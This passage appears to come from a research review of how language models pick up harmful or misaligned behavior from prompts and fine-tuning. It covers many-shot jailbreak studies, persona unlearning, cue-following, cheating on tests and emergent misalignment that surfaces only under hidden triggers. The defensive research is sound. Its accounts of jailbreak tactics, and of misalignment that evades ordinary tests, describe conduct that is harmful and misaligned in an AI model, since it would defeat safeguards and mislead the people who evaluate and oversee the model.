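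To block the harmful lesson without blocking useful ones, a developer needs to know what the model learns from seeing an assistant comply. It might learn to answer every request, or to answer harmful requests in particular. To tell these apart, Dai and Patel mixed demonstrations of answering harmful requests with demonstrations of answering harmless ones (*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, 2026). They tested four models on 1,404 new harmful requests, with up to 128 demonstrations in the main comparison.

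If the models had learned only to comply, both types of demonstration would have had the same effect. But when Dai and Patel kept the total fixed and changed the mix, harmful compliance changed in all four models, though only slightly in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They then kept the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ · ln(harmful demonstrations + 1) + β₂ · ln(harmless demonstrations + 1).

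A β₂ of zero means the harmless demonstrations have no effect. The last column gives the change in log-odds that each fitted β₂ implies for 32 harmless demonstrations.

| Model | β₂ | Effect of 32 harmless demonstrations (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | −0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | −0.62 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, final version | −0.012 | −0.04 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, after supervised fine-tuning only | +0.092 | +0.32 |
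| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | +0.11 |

In Gemma and Llama, 32 harmless demonstrations cut the odds of a harmful answer roughly in half. Dai and Patel suggest that the demonstrations strengthen the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. Under the simplest Bayesian account, they should have no effect, because a safe assistant and a harmful one would both answer harmless questions. But the questions may be evidence of an ordinary assistant, since conversations about everyday subjects are more typical of one.

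The extra text itself could also be responsible, as it was for some of the quirks that Murray and colleagues studied. The experiment had no control that used another kind of neutral text. But the harmless demonstrations always came first, so they did not move the harmful ones further from the final request.

The OLMo results show that training can change how a model interprets demonstrations. After supervised fine-tuning, examples of ordinary helpfulness made OLMo more willing to answer harmful requests. This effect was no longer detectable after DPO, the next stage, and did not return after reinforcement learning. A test without demonstrations would not reveal this change. The finding is limited to harmless demonstrations and one family of models. Harmful demonstrations still raised compliance in the final version.

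The small positive effect in GPT-OSS-20B is less certain. Its p-value of 0.011 was calculated as if about 42,000 answers were independent, although they come from the same 1,404 requests.

The variety of the demonstrations also affects what the model learns from them. Anil and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 began to help with deception after demonstrations from a mix of other harmful categories, but not after demonstrations of discrimination alone. Varied examples apparently lead the model to learn a general rule about harmful requests rather than a rule about one subject.

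#### Refusing while still learning

A model can refuse a harmful request and still copy the format of the demonstrations in its prompt. Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the word "Answer:" and checked whether the models copied it. Llama did so in 86.9% of its refusals. Gemma copied the format much less when it refused. When the demonstrations opened with a more agreeable phrase, Gemma copied it in 0.1% of refusals and 52.1% of compliant answers. Llama, at least, can refuse without ignoring the context, so training could in principle reduce what it learns from demonstrations about harmful requests without reducing what it learns about format.

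Compliance also depended on the order of the demonstrations. With 32 of each type, it was higher when the harmful ones came last than when they came first, by 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. A single slope for each model averages over this effect, so curves from studies that order their demonstrations differently aren't strictly comparable.

### Newer models

Reasoning before answering gives a model another way to resist demonstrations. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on math problems. Each prompt included demonstrations of wrong answers, such as the correct answer plus one, in a part that the model was instructed to ignore. The attack succeeded more often with more demonstrations. But for any fixed number of demonstrations, its success rate tended to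 zero as the models used more computation for reasoning, without any training against the attack.

The results were less clear for harmful requests. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, but up to 25% of the time after Zaremba and colleagues reworded the requests, and more reasoning did not clearly help. They point out that people often disagree about whether an answer to such a request breaks the rules. More reasoning can't settle what an unclear rule requires, though it helps a model apply a clear one.

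Later models resist better than Claude 2.0 did, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Chen and colleagues found that prompts with 256 demonstrations succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3, and that both rates had risen with the number of demonstrations. Dai and Patel tested GPT-OSS-20B with up to 128 demonstrations, and its compliance stayed low. They suspect that OpenAI trained it against this kind of prompt.

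OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra credits new training techniques with making the model much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. On a set of jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. Astra's log-odds of refusing are about 2 nats higher, but a single average over many jailbreaks can't show whether the intercept or the slope changed.

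Developers also still screen requests outside the model. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. It accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless uses while it works to make the classifiers more accurate.

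## Training against behavior elicited by instructions and cues

A short instruction, such as "be rude" in a system prompt, can change a model's behavior as much as a long series of demonstrations. A brief cue can also change it. If a user adds "I believe the answer is B" to a question, models often choose B even when B is wrong and they would have answered correctly without the cue. Developers have tried to train models to ignore such instructions or cues while still using the rest of their context.

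### When a persona counts as inaccessible

A trained character can make a model resist some harmful persona prompts, but Li and colleagues want the persona to be unavailable however a prompt requests it. Under their definition of an inaccessible persona, given earlier, a single prompt that elicits the persona makes it accessible, even if its average expression over many contexts is low. The definition covers only behavior, so a model could meet it and still explain what a rude person is like. It also doesn't distinguish a model that is unable to be rude from one that is unwilling.

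Li and colleagues' benchmark, PersonaUnlearnBench, covers five personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil) in six models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each persona has a desirable counterpart, such as a respectful assistant for the impolite one. To produce training data, each model answers 150 questions under pairs of instructions, one requesting the persona and the other its counterpart. The researchers keep 400 pairs in which each answer clearly shows the requested character, and test on new questions and instructions.

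A judge model grades how strongly the persona shows, from 0 to 4. The forgetting score is 25 × (4 − average grade), so 100 means no trace of the persona. Other scores, also out of 100, measure the counterpart persona, answer quality, and general ability on four standard tests.

### Suppressing answers without suppressing the persona

Most methods for making a model forget target particular content, such as a book or a set of facts, but a persona has no fixed content. For example, a rude model can insult someone in countless ways.

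This explains why NPO left Llama with a forgetting score of only 8.5 for rudeness after 30 training steps in the test described earlier. The model correctly predicted 80% of the tokens in the original rude replies, down from 98%, and a measure of how much of each reply's ending it could reproduce fell from 0.219 to 0.042. But the model wrote new rude replies instead. GA's high score was misleading, as was the 75.0 for another method, RMU, because the output had collapsed in both cases. The judge could grade only 19 of GA's 250 answers and 3 of RMU's.

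NPO did better in a longer test with 75 steps and settings tuned for each case. In Llama, it scored 99.5 for sycophancy and 99.9 for apathy, but only 49.0 for rudeness and 8.8 for hallucination. In Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 1.4 for rudeness. NPO can therefore suppress some personas, but a developer could not predict which ones.

### How PACE works

Li and colleagues propose a method called PACE, which changes how the model processes a request for the persona before it writes any answer.

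1. Find a persona direction at each layer, much as for activation steering, by comparing the model's average activations over the persona and counterpart answers to the same questions.
2. Choose a layer to edit. Find the layers where the direction best separates the two kinds of prompt, then subtract it while the model writes and check how much the persona weakens.
3. Give the original model each question with the counterpart instruction, and store its activations at the last token of the prompt.
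4. Train the weights so that the activations after a persona instruction become more like the stored ones.

The loss in the last step has two terms. Let s be the component of the current activations along the persona direction, and s′ the same component of the stored activations. The erasure term is

max(0, s − s′ + m),

where m is a safety margin. It penalizes the model until the persona component is at least m below its value under the good instruction, then has no further effect. The anchor term is one minus the cosine similarity between the rest of the current activations and the rest of the stored ones. It gives the model a coherent alternative to the persona, so that it doesn't collapse as GA and RMU did.

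For sycophancy in Gemma-4-12B, the forgetting score was 59.2 with both the erasure and anchor terms, but only 18.3 with erasure alone and 14.9 with the anchor alone. Better settings later raised the combined score to 77.9.

In effect, PACE trains the model to process a request for rudeness as if it were a request for respect. On the Bayesian account, this makes the instruction weaker evidence for the rude mode but may leave the mode's prior unchanged. If so, other evidence, such as a long run of rude demonstrations, might still bring the rudeness back, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

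### Results and costs

The table gives forgetting scores before and after PACE, which had the highest score of any tested method for every persona except evil in Qwen.

| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 → 100 | 0.5 → 79.6 | 0.2 → 77.9 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 → 93.6 | 5.2 → 94.2 | 7.9 → 75.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 → 100 | 21.5 → 100 | 33.4 → 100 |
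| Evil | 64.1 → 100 | 83.4 → 97.6 | 26.9 → 97.8 |

There was less of the evil persona to remove, because Llama and especially Qwen often refused to adopt it. The lowest final score was for hallucination in Gemma. In that case, the chosen layer separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, but subtracting the direction had reduced hallucination by only 1.5 points out of 100. A direction can therefore show which persona the model was prompted to adopt but have little effect on its answer.

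General ability, averaged across tests, fell by 2.6 to 4.9 points in Llama and 2.4 to 5.7 in Gemma. In Qwen, the change ranged from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 3.6. Losses on some single tests were larger. Removing rudeness lowered Llama's score on following instructions by 10.5 points and Gemma's score on general knowledge by 13.9. In the larger Qwen3.8-27B, where Li and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, removing apathy lowered general ability from 70.0 to 58.9.

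Some of the new answers were also unhelpful. In one test with a rude system prompt, a user asked the edited Llama whether to spend an emergency fund on a medical bill or negotiate a payment plan. It said it couldn't give personalized advice and offered general guidance instead. The answer scored 100 for forgetting but 50 for quality. On average, though, answer quality improved for most personas and fell mainly for hallucination.

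The benchmark doesn't test whether the edited models still follow other persona instructions, such as a request to talk like a pirate. It checks only the counterpart persona, which is close to an assistant's default behavior, so a model that had stopped following persona instructions altogether could still score well on both forgetting and the counterpart. Llama's drop on the instruction-following test makes this a real possibility.

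### Attempts to bring the persona back

Li and colleagues chose PACE's settings from 12 combinations for each persona and model. To test PACE on prompts they hadn't used to choose the settings, they wrote 50 new questions and five new instructions per persona for Llama. PACE scored between 95 and 100. Its scores also stayed high over five-turn conversations, with a low of 86.5 for hallucination, and the rude persona did not return in Chinese, French, Spanish or German.

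A second model then tried to recover each persona by adding text around the user's question. It made five attempts per question and could read the earlier replies before each new attempt. Only the reply that showed the persona most strongly counted toward the score.

| Persona | Ordinary prompts | Strongest of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 99.5 | 75.5 |
| Hallucinating | 90.5 | 70.5 |
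| Impolite | 100 | 100 |

The scores for apathy and evil under attack were 99.0 and 91.5. Choosing the worst of five replies would lower a score somewhat even if the attacker learned nothing between attempts. Still, the sycophancy score of 75.5 means that the most sycophantic of the five replies averaged about 1 out of 4. That average could reflect slight sycophancy in most of these replies or complete sycophancy in a quarter of them.

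No tested context brought rudeness back in Llama, so PACE appears to have removed it there. PACE only overrode sycophancy and hallucination. These two are probably harder to remove because ordinary assistants flatter users and invent facts without being told to, but are rarely rude. All the results come from one training run per case, with a model as the judge.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

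Consistency training, the standard remedy for cue following, teaches a model to give the same answer with and without the cue. Training a model to ignore cues entirely would be a mistake if the cues are sometimes right. A user who suggests an answer may know the subject, and a good assistant should take the suggestion seriously without simply adopting it.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions on the same data:

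- BCT fine-tunes the model to give, with the cue present, the answer it gave without the cue.
- ACT makes the model's activations on the prompt with the cue match those on the prompt without it.
- AttCT does the same for attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others.
- RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the suggested option about equally common with and without the cue.

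They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The table gives the share of questions on which a misleading cue changed a correct answer to the suggested wrong one. The other cues include a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation and examples with wrong labels.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, five other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, five other cues |
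|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

Every method reduced the effect of the cue used in training, but this benefit carried over only partly to other cues. RMCT's results for Gemma look better than they are because that model answered D to 54% of questions when given no cue, and a model that favors D will seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C.

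#### Right cues lose their influence too

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the models had learned when to trust a cue. They took questions that the models got wrong without a cue and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, Llama followed 66% of the right suggestions and 57% of the wrong ones. After ACT, it followed 18% and 15%. Across all four methods and both models, the drop for right suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 larger than the drop for wrong ones.

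The training objective explains much of this, since a model satisfies it perfectly by ignoring the cue. The suggestions in the training data also provided no evidence for the suggested answers. They were right for only 239 of the 1,213 questions, or about 20%, while a random letter would be right 25% of the time on a question with four options.

The test may also be too hard for such small models. A model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling a right suggestion from a wrong one, and the original models followed right suggestions only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones.

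Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by using the correct answers to choose its training targets. They kept the model's answer when it was right, corrected it when the cue was right and the model was wrong, and dropped the remaining questions. This reduced Gemma's rate of following right cues by 24 points and wrong cues by 23, compared with 38 and 30 for ordinary BCT. The change weakened BCT's effect on both kinds of cue without making it selective.

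A different reward may work better. Gupta and colleagues cite *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers, with cues that were right half the time. The models' performance did not get worse when the cue was right.

Consistency training also depends on the model behaving well without the cue, because it teaches the model to behave the same way when the cue is present. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Gupta et al., 2026) found that it made already sycophantic models more sycophantic. The method can therefore reinforce a trained disposition, even though it is a remedy for prompted ones.

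#### Moving the cue

The effect also depended on the cue's position. The next table shows the share of harmful cue following that each method removed when the cue came before the question, as in training, and when it came at the end of the prompt.

| Training | Gemma, before the question | Gemma, at the end | Llama, before the question | Llama, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95% | 18% | 72% | −21% |
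| ACT | 92% | 9% | 93% | 7% |
| AttCT | 91% | 3% | 92% | 5% |
| RMCT | 92% | 38% | 97% | 62% |

The negative number means BCT made Llama follow late cues more often than before. Late cues were stronger to begin with, but the difference remained when Gupta and colleagues compared early and late cues of similar strength. Wording mattered much less than position. New phrasings of the suggestion lost about as much influence as the trained ones when placed before the answer options.

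With training cues at all four tested positions, BCT reduced Gemma's following of late cues by 93% and Llama's by 55%. But in Llama, this placement lowered BCT's benefit for cues before the question from 72% to 38%.

The errors that remained after training depended on the same few attention heads as before. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of those heads with their values from the prompt without the cue, 60 to 91% of the remaining errors disappeared. Replacing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Consistency training had therefore weakened the effect of the trained cue, but the model could still respond to cues through the same heads.

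### What returns after further training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after fixing a problem, and users of open models can do so at any time. Li and colleagues did not test whether the effects of PACE last through further fine-tuning, but Gupta and colleagues tested this for consistency training by fine-tuning each model for 125 steps on ordinary instructions and answers.

Cue following increased in every model, including the original ones. In Llama, it rose from 56% to 70% without consistency training and from 4% to 19% after RMCT. These increases of 14 and 15 percentage points are almost the same, which suggests the fine-tuning simply made all the models more inclined to follow cues.

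The comparison is different in log-odds, which rose by 0.62 nats in the original Llama and by 1.76 after RMCT. A rise of 0.62 would have taken the RMCT model only to about 8%, so that model lost more than the general drift explains. After BCT and AttCT, the rise was close to the original model's on both scales. These estimates are rough because they rest on about 120 questions and three training runs per method.

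#### Retraining on the bad behavior

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) created models with known faults, suppressed the faults, and then trained the models further. One fault was cheating on multiple-choice questions by following a planted cue to a wrong option. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b already did this on 26.1% of the questions it could answer correctly without the cue. Training on 2,000 examples, most of which showed cheating, raised the rate to 70.3%.

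To suppress the cheating, He and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 questions with misleading cues. In supervised fine-tuning, the model was trained on sound reasoning and correct answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it wrote several answers to each question and was rewarded for the correct ones.

A variant called PEARL saves answers from the cheating model, cuts them off at random points, and has the model being trained continue from there. The reward depends only on the continuation. The model therefore practices recovering from answers that have already begun to go wrong, which it would rarely produce itself once cheating had become uncommon.

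The table gives the cheating rate right after suppression and after different kinds of further training.

| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples | After 500 examples from the cheating data | After 2,000 examples from the cheating data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

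PEARL had the lowest rate at every stage, but the log-odds suggest that it did not slow the relapse. The ordinary reasoning examples raised the log-odds by about 0.7 nats for all three methods. The 2,000 examples from the cheating data raised them by 2.6 nats after PEARL, compared with 2.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.1 after GRPO. PEARL's advantage came from suppressing the behavior more strongly initially. However, its starting rate of 2.0% is uncertain because it represents only two or three questions per run.

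The ranking changed in the smaller Qwen3-4B, where supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against further training on 2,000 examples from the cheating data. GRPO alone failed to suppress cheating in that model, leaving the rate at 74.8%, but further training on the 6,000 reasoning examples lowered it to 5.2%. Further training can therefore also weaken an unwanted disposition, even when the data is unrelated to it.

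#### A fault without a cue

The other fault was emergent misalignment, which He and colleagues produced in gpt-oss-20b with 6,000 examples of insecure code. No single cue triggered it, so they suppressed it with 500 general safety questions. In this comparison, the GRPO and PEARL models first had a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Misaligned answers before retraining | After 18,000 examples of insecure code |
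|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Here PEARL did slow the relapse. The log-odds rose by 0.5 nats, compared with 1.5 after supervised fine-tuning. PEARL uses up to three times as many attempts as GRPO, but it still did better when GRPO had the same number, so the extra computation doesn't explain the difference.

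If a suppressed behavior returns after retraining on bad data, it may have remained in the weights, or the model may have learned it again. The original model, which never had the fault, is an important control for distinguishing these cases. All three suppressed models became misaligned less readily than the original, so their relapse is weak evidence that the misalignment had remained in the weights.

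GPT-4o-mini provided PEARL's reward and also judged the final answers, so the model might have learned to write answers that only this judge would rate as aligned. But three other judges rated no more than 1.4% of its answers as misaligned at any stage. Training on ordinary reasoning data did not bring the misalignment back, and after supervised suppression it lowered the rate from 3.6% to 0.9%.

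The main test used eight open-ended questions, and PEARL did almost as well on 48 others. Neither set was designed to include cues from the insecure-code data, so both could miss the kind of conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

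## When training ties a behavior to the context it was trained in

Training on bad data can leave a model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles that data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on rude answers to cooking questions. Two rules fit the examples equally well, "be rude" and "be rude about cooking". A simple equation separates them:

log-odds of rudeness = b + w·f.

- f is 1 if the prompt contains a cue from the training data, here cooking, and 0 if it doesn't.
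- b is the log-odds of rudeness without the cue.
- w is the extra effect of the cue.

Let b be the model's tendency to be rude with or without the cue, and w the amount the cue adds. Every rude example contains the cue, so the examples raise b + w but don't determine how much each part increases. If the developer adds polite answers about other subjects, those lower b, and the model can fit both kinds of data by raising w. A test with ordinary questions, which lack the cue, measures only b.

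To explain their results, Dubiński and colleagues similarly propose that fine-tuning both shifts a model's overall tendencies and creates tendencies tied to features of the context, such as code templates. Common remedies reduce the overall shift but may not eliminate the tendencies tied to context.

### Emergent misalignment with and without a cue

After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on insecure code, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Their answers were misaligned 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked coding. Evoking coding therefore raised the log-odds of a misaligned answer by about 2 nats, even though nobody had tried to suppress the behavior.

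Misalignment that appears only with such cues is called conditional misalignment. When the cue is present, the misalignment is still broad, and models give harmful advice and endorse extreme views on subjects unrelated to the training data.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on requests for insecure code that gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. These models seemed to stay aligned. Dubiński and colleagues retested this in GPT-4.1 with questions that, like the training requests, asked for material for a class. Misaligned answers rose from nearly zero to 7.1%. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%, so the effect varies between models.

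### Mixing in benign data

Real training sets usually contain far more good data than bad. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, first without a system prompt and then with one instructing them to fill in a template and format their answers as Python strings. The prompt did not mention security or harm.

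| Model | No system prompt, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | At most 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | At most 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested GPT-4o after training on the mixture with 90% insecure code, but without the coding prompt, would probably conclude that the benign data had prevented misalignment. With the prompt, the log-odds of a misaligned answer were at least 4.4 nats higher. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment, and even 5% left some misalignment under the coding prompt.

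The averages hide large differences between questions. When asked to name one wish, GPT-4o gave the most misaligned answers after training on data with an intermediate share of insecure code, and fewer when the share was higher. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the difference was too large to be noise.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. It gave them 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It gave none when the user was bored on a road trip or asked about quick money in general. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o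 on a standard test of truthfulness, so this test would not have revealed the problem either.

### Benign training afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late can train the model further on good data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. After all 10,000, the model almost never gave misaligned answers when it had no system prompt. With the coding prompt, it gave them about ten times as often. The rate was 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o, but this was only about 10 answers in 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions.

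Training on the benign conversations after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. Mixed together, the 6,000 insecure examples and 10,000 conversations would be about 38% insecure code, and mixtures on either side of that share gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time under the same prompt. This is probably because insecure examples in a mixture keep raising b + w until training ends, while nothing raises it during later benign training, and lowering b also lowers the sum.

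Safety training on conversations may do less to correct a model's behavior in other kinds of work. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found this in 2025 in models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning at Anthropic. Safety training on chat prompts removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

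Even an imperfect remedy can make a model much safer overall. Without benign data mixed into training, GPT-4o's rates were 20% without a coding cue and 65% with one. With 10% benign data, they were at most 0.4% and 25%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different coding prompts. If one conversation in 100 contains the cue, mixing lowers the overall rate from about 20% to 0.6%. If half of them do, as in a product for programmers, the rate falls from about 43% to 13%.

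### Asking for the behavior during training

Inoculation prompting uses a model's tendency to tie behavior to context. The developer trains the model on examples that include a prompt asking for or excusing the unwanted behavior, then deploys the model without that prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues introduced the method at the same time in 2025, in two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

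Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the behavior less surprising. When a model has two possible responses, a training step on one of them raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that response. If the model would be rude one time in a thousand, a rude example pushes with a strength of 0.999. If a prompt has already made rudeness 90% likely, the strength is only 0.1. Because the prompt already accounts for most of the rudeness, training does little to raise b.

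In the simplest demonstration, GPT-4.1 was trained on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with a system prompt that described it as always speaking Spanish. Without that prompt, the trained model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Using a system prompt during training that described the model as malicious and evil sharply reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on cheating, and on unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset.

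The effect depended on what the prompt meant. A prompt describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment from training on insecure code, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, telling the model that it was Bob inoculated it against Spanish, which the name could not have done before. The same procedure worked less well for an assistant called Alice who writes in capitals.

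Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on four kinds of flawed data. In one experiment, they trained the base version of Qwen2-7B on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for hard-coded answers, the model later wrote more correct programs and hard-coded answers less often. Every inoculation prompt in this experiment did better than Lyu and colleagues' method of adding a safety instruction only at deployment.

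Prompts that elicited the behavior more strongly before training usually inoculated better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The exception was the Qwen base model. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, but they still reduced its cheating afterward. The prompts can't have worked by making cheating less surprising at the start of training, though the model may have learned to follow them as training went on. Wording could also have effects that are hard to predict. In a test of sycophancy, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct made the instruction much less effective.

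Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% with inoculation in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic has since begun using the method to train Claude.

### Harmless prompts that bring the behavior back

Tan and colleagues found an odd exception in their results, where a system prompt telling an inoculated model that it writes secure code could bring the misalignment back. To explore this, Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt and tested them under other prompts.

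Some harmless prompts produced misaligned answers, including one for a truth-seeking AI and one for a direct, honest assistant. A prompt that encouraged political incorrectness had an especially strong effect. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code both stayed aligned under these prompts, so the sensitivity came from the misaligned model's training.

Instructions with the opposite meaning can also work as triggers. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that gives models Adolf Hitler's persona through answers that match his biography, tied to an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, models that saw this format gave his name as their own 31% of the time. They trained ten more models with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. When tested without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave his name in at most 1% of answers, and inoculation failed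 completely in only one.

Restoring the inoculation prompt brought the persona back nearly every time, far above the original 31%. A prompt to be funny in role-play brought it back in 0 to 90% of answers, depending on the model. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought it back at substantial rates. When the inoculation prompt was instead about a well-known person from the 20th century, only close variants of it brought the persona back.

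In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of harmless trigger on three sets of inoculated models. The prompts negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure with other content, reused its keywords in a harmless way, or gave the model a job related to the training data. All four could bring the unwanted behavior back. Negation may offer so little protection because a denial shares most of its words with the statement it denies.

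### Does inoculation prevent the behavior or hide it?

If inoculation works only by making the training data less surprising, the model never acquires much of the general behavior. It may instead acquire the behavior in full and tie it to the prompt. Both explanations predict good answers when the prompt is absent.

In separate work that Riché and colleagues cite, Riché and Warncke argue that the second account plays a large role. They found that a fixed training prompt can make any trait depend on that prompt, including traits the developer wants to keep. Some of inoculation's apparent success would then come from testing models under conditions unlike those in training, as happened when Lyu and colleagues changed the template.

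Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than descriptions of the cheating, and Tan and colleagues found that a coding prompt without any mention of the errors did not work at all. The prompt's meaning therefore matters, and hiding a behavior behind an arbitrary prompt can account for only part of the benefit in those experiments.

If a model behaves badly when the inoculation prompt is restored, that alone does not show that training tied the behavior to the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by Joseph Bejjani on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained on risky financial advice. The prompts that best prevented misalignment also triggered it most strongly when he restored them, with a nearly perfect correlation. That could mean that training had made the behavior depend on the prompt. However, a prompt that strongly elicits bad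 behavior should both inoculate well and elicit bad behavior from a model that has had no such training. Isolating what training added requires comparing that model with the trained one under the same prompt.

Harmless triggers are better evidence because they have no effect on the original model. Tests with them show that inoculation does hide some misalignment, at least when a model is fine-tuned on other models' answers. Inoculation also reduces misalignment in ordinary conversations, and it can reduce misalignment under the triggers too, though in the Hitler experiment it made a trigger stronger.

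### Training on the model's own answers

The experiments so far mostly trained models on text that other models or people had written. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, which it should already be more likely to produce. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by asking GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly and all other requests truthfully, then fine-tuning it on its own wrong answers with the same instruction. Training a model on exactly what it would have written changes almost nothing, so they kept only answers in which no word began with "a".

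With that instruction restored, the model trained on its own wrong answers gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from Qwen3-32B. The instruction was to be truthful about everything except trivia, so these misaligned answers went against both the prompt and the model's earlier training. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under a harmless variant of the instruction or under one with the opposite meaning.

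With a longer instruction, training a model on its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B. When Dubiński and colleagues varied the source of the answers in five steps, conditional misalignment rose as the training text became less probable under the model being trained. This fits the idea that improbable training text causes the unwanted learning.

Reasoning in the training data helped too. For DeepSeek, misalignment under the restored instruction was 18.4% after training on another model's ordinary answers. It was 3.1% when the answers came with reasoning, which often included an explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer. Removing the reasoning but leaving its empty tags still gave a rate of 6.3%. In log-odds, 1.2 nats of the 2.0-nat improvement came without any reasoning text. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the format alone may have an effect. The answers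 may also have differed, because the model that wrote them had reasoned first.

These results help explain why inoculation looked better at Anthropic. The models there trained on their own attempts and reasoned throughout, and they were tested without the inoculation prompt. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added an inoculation prompt to finished attempts and fine-tuned on them, they found misalignment again, mainly in tests of agents. Another possible explanation is that the trained behavior was cheating on tasks, which Dubiński and colleagues consider less closely associated with evil than insecure code or a Nazi persona. They have not tested these explanations in full reinforcement learning.

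### Predicting which prompts will work as triggers

A developer can't test every prompt, so it would help to know which ones to try. Similar wording is a poor guide, since a prompt about secure code shares few words with one about a malicious assistant. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared prompts by their effect on the model's activations.

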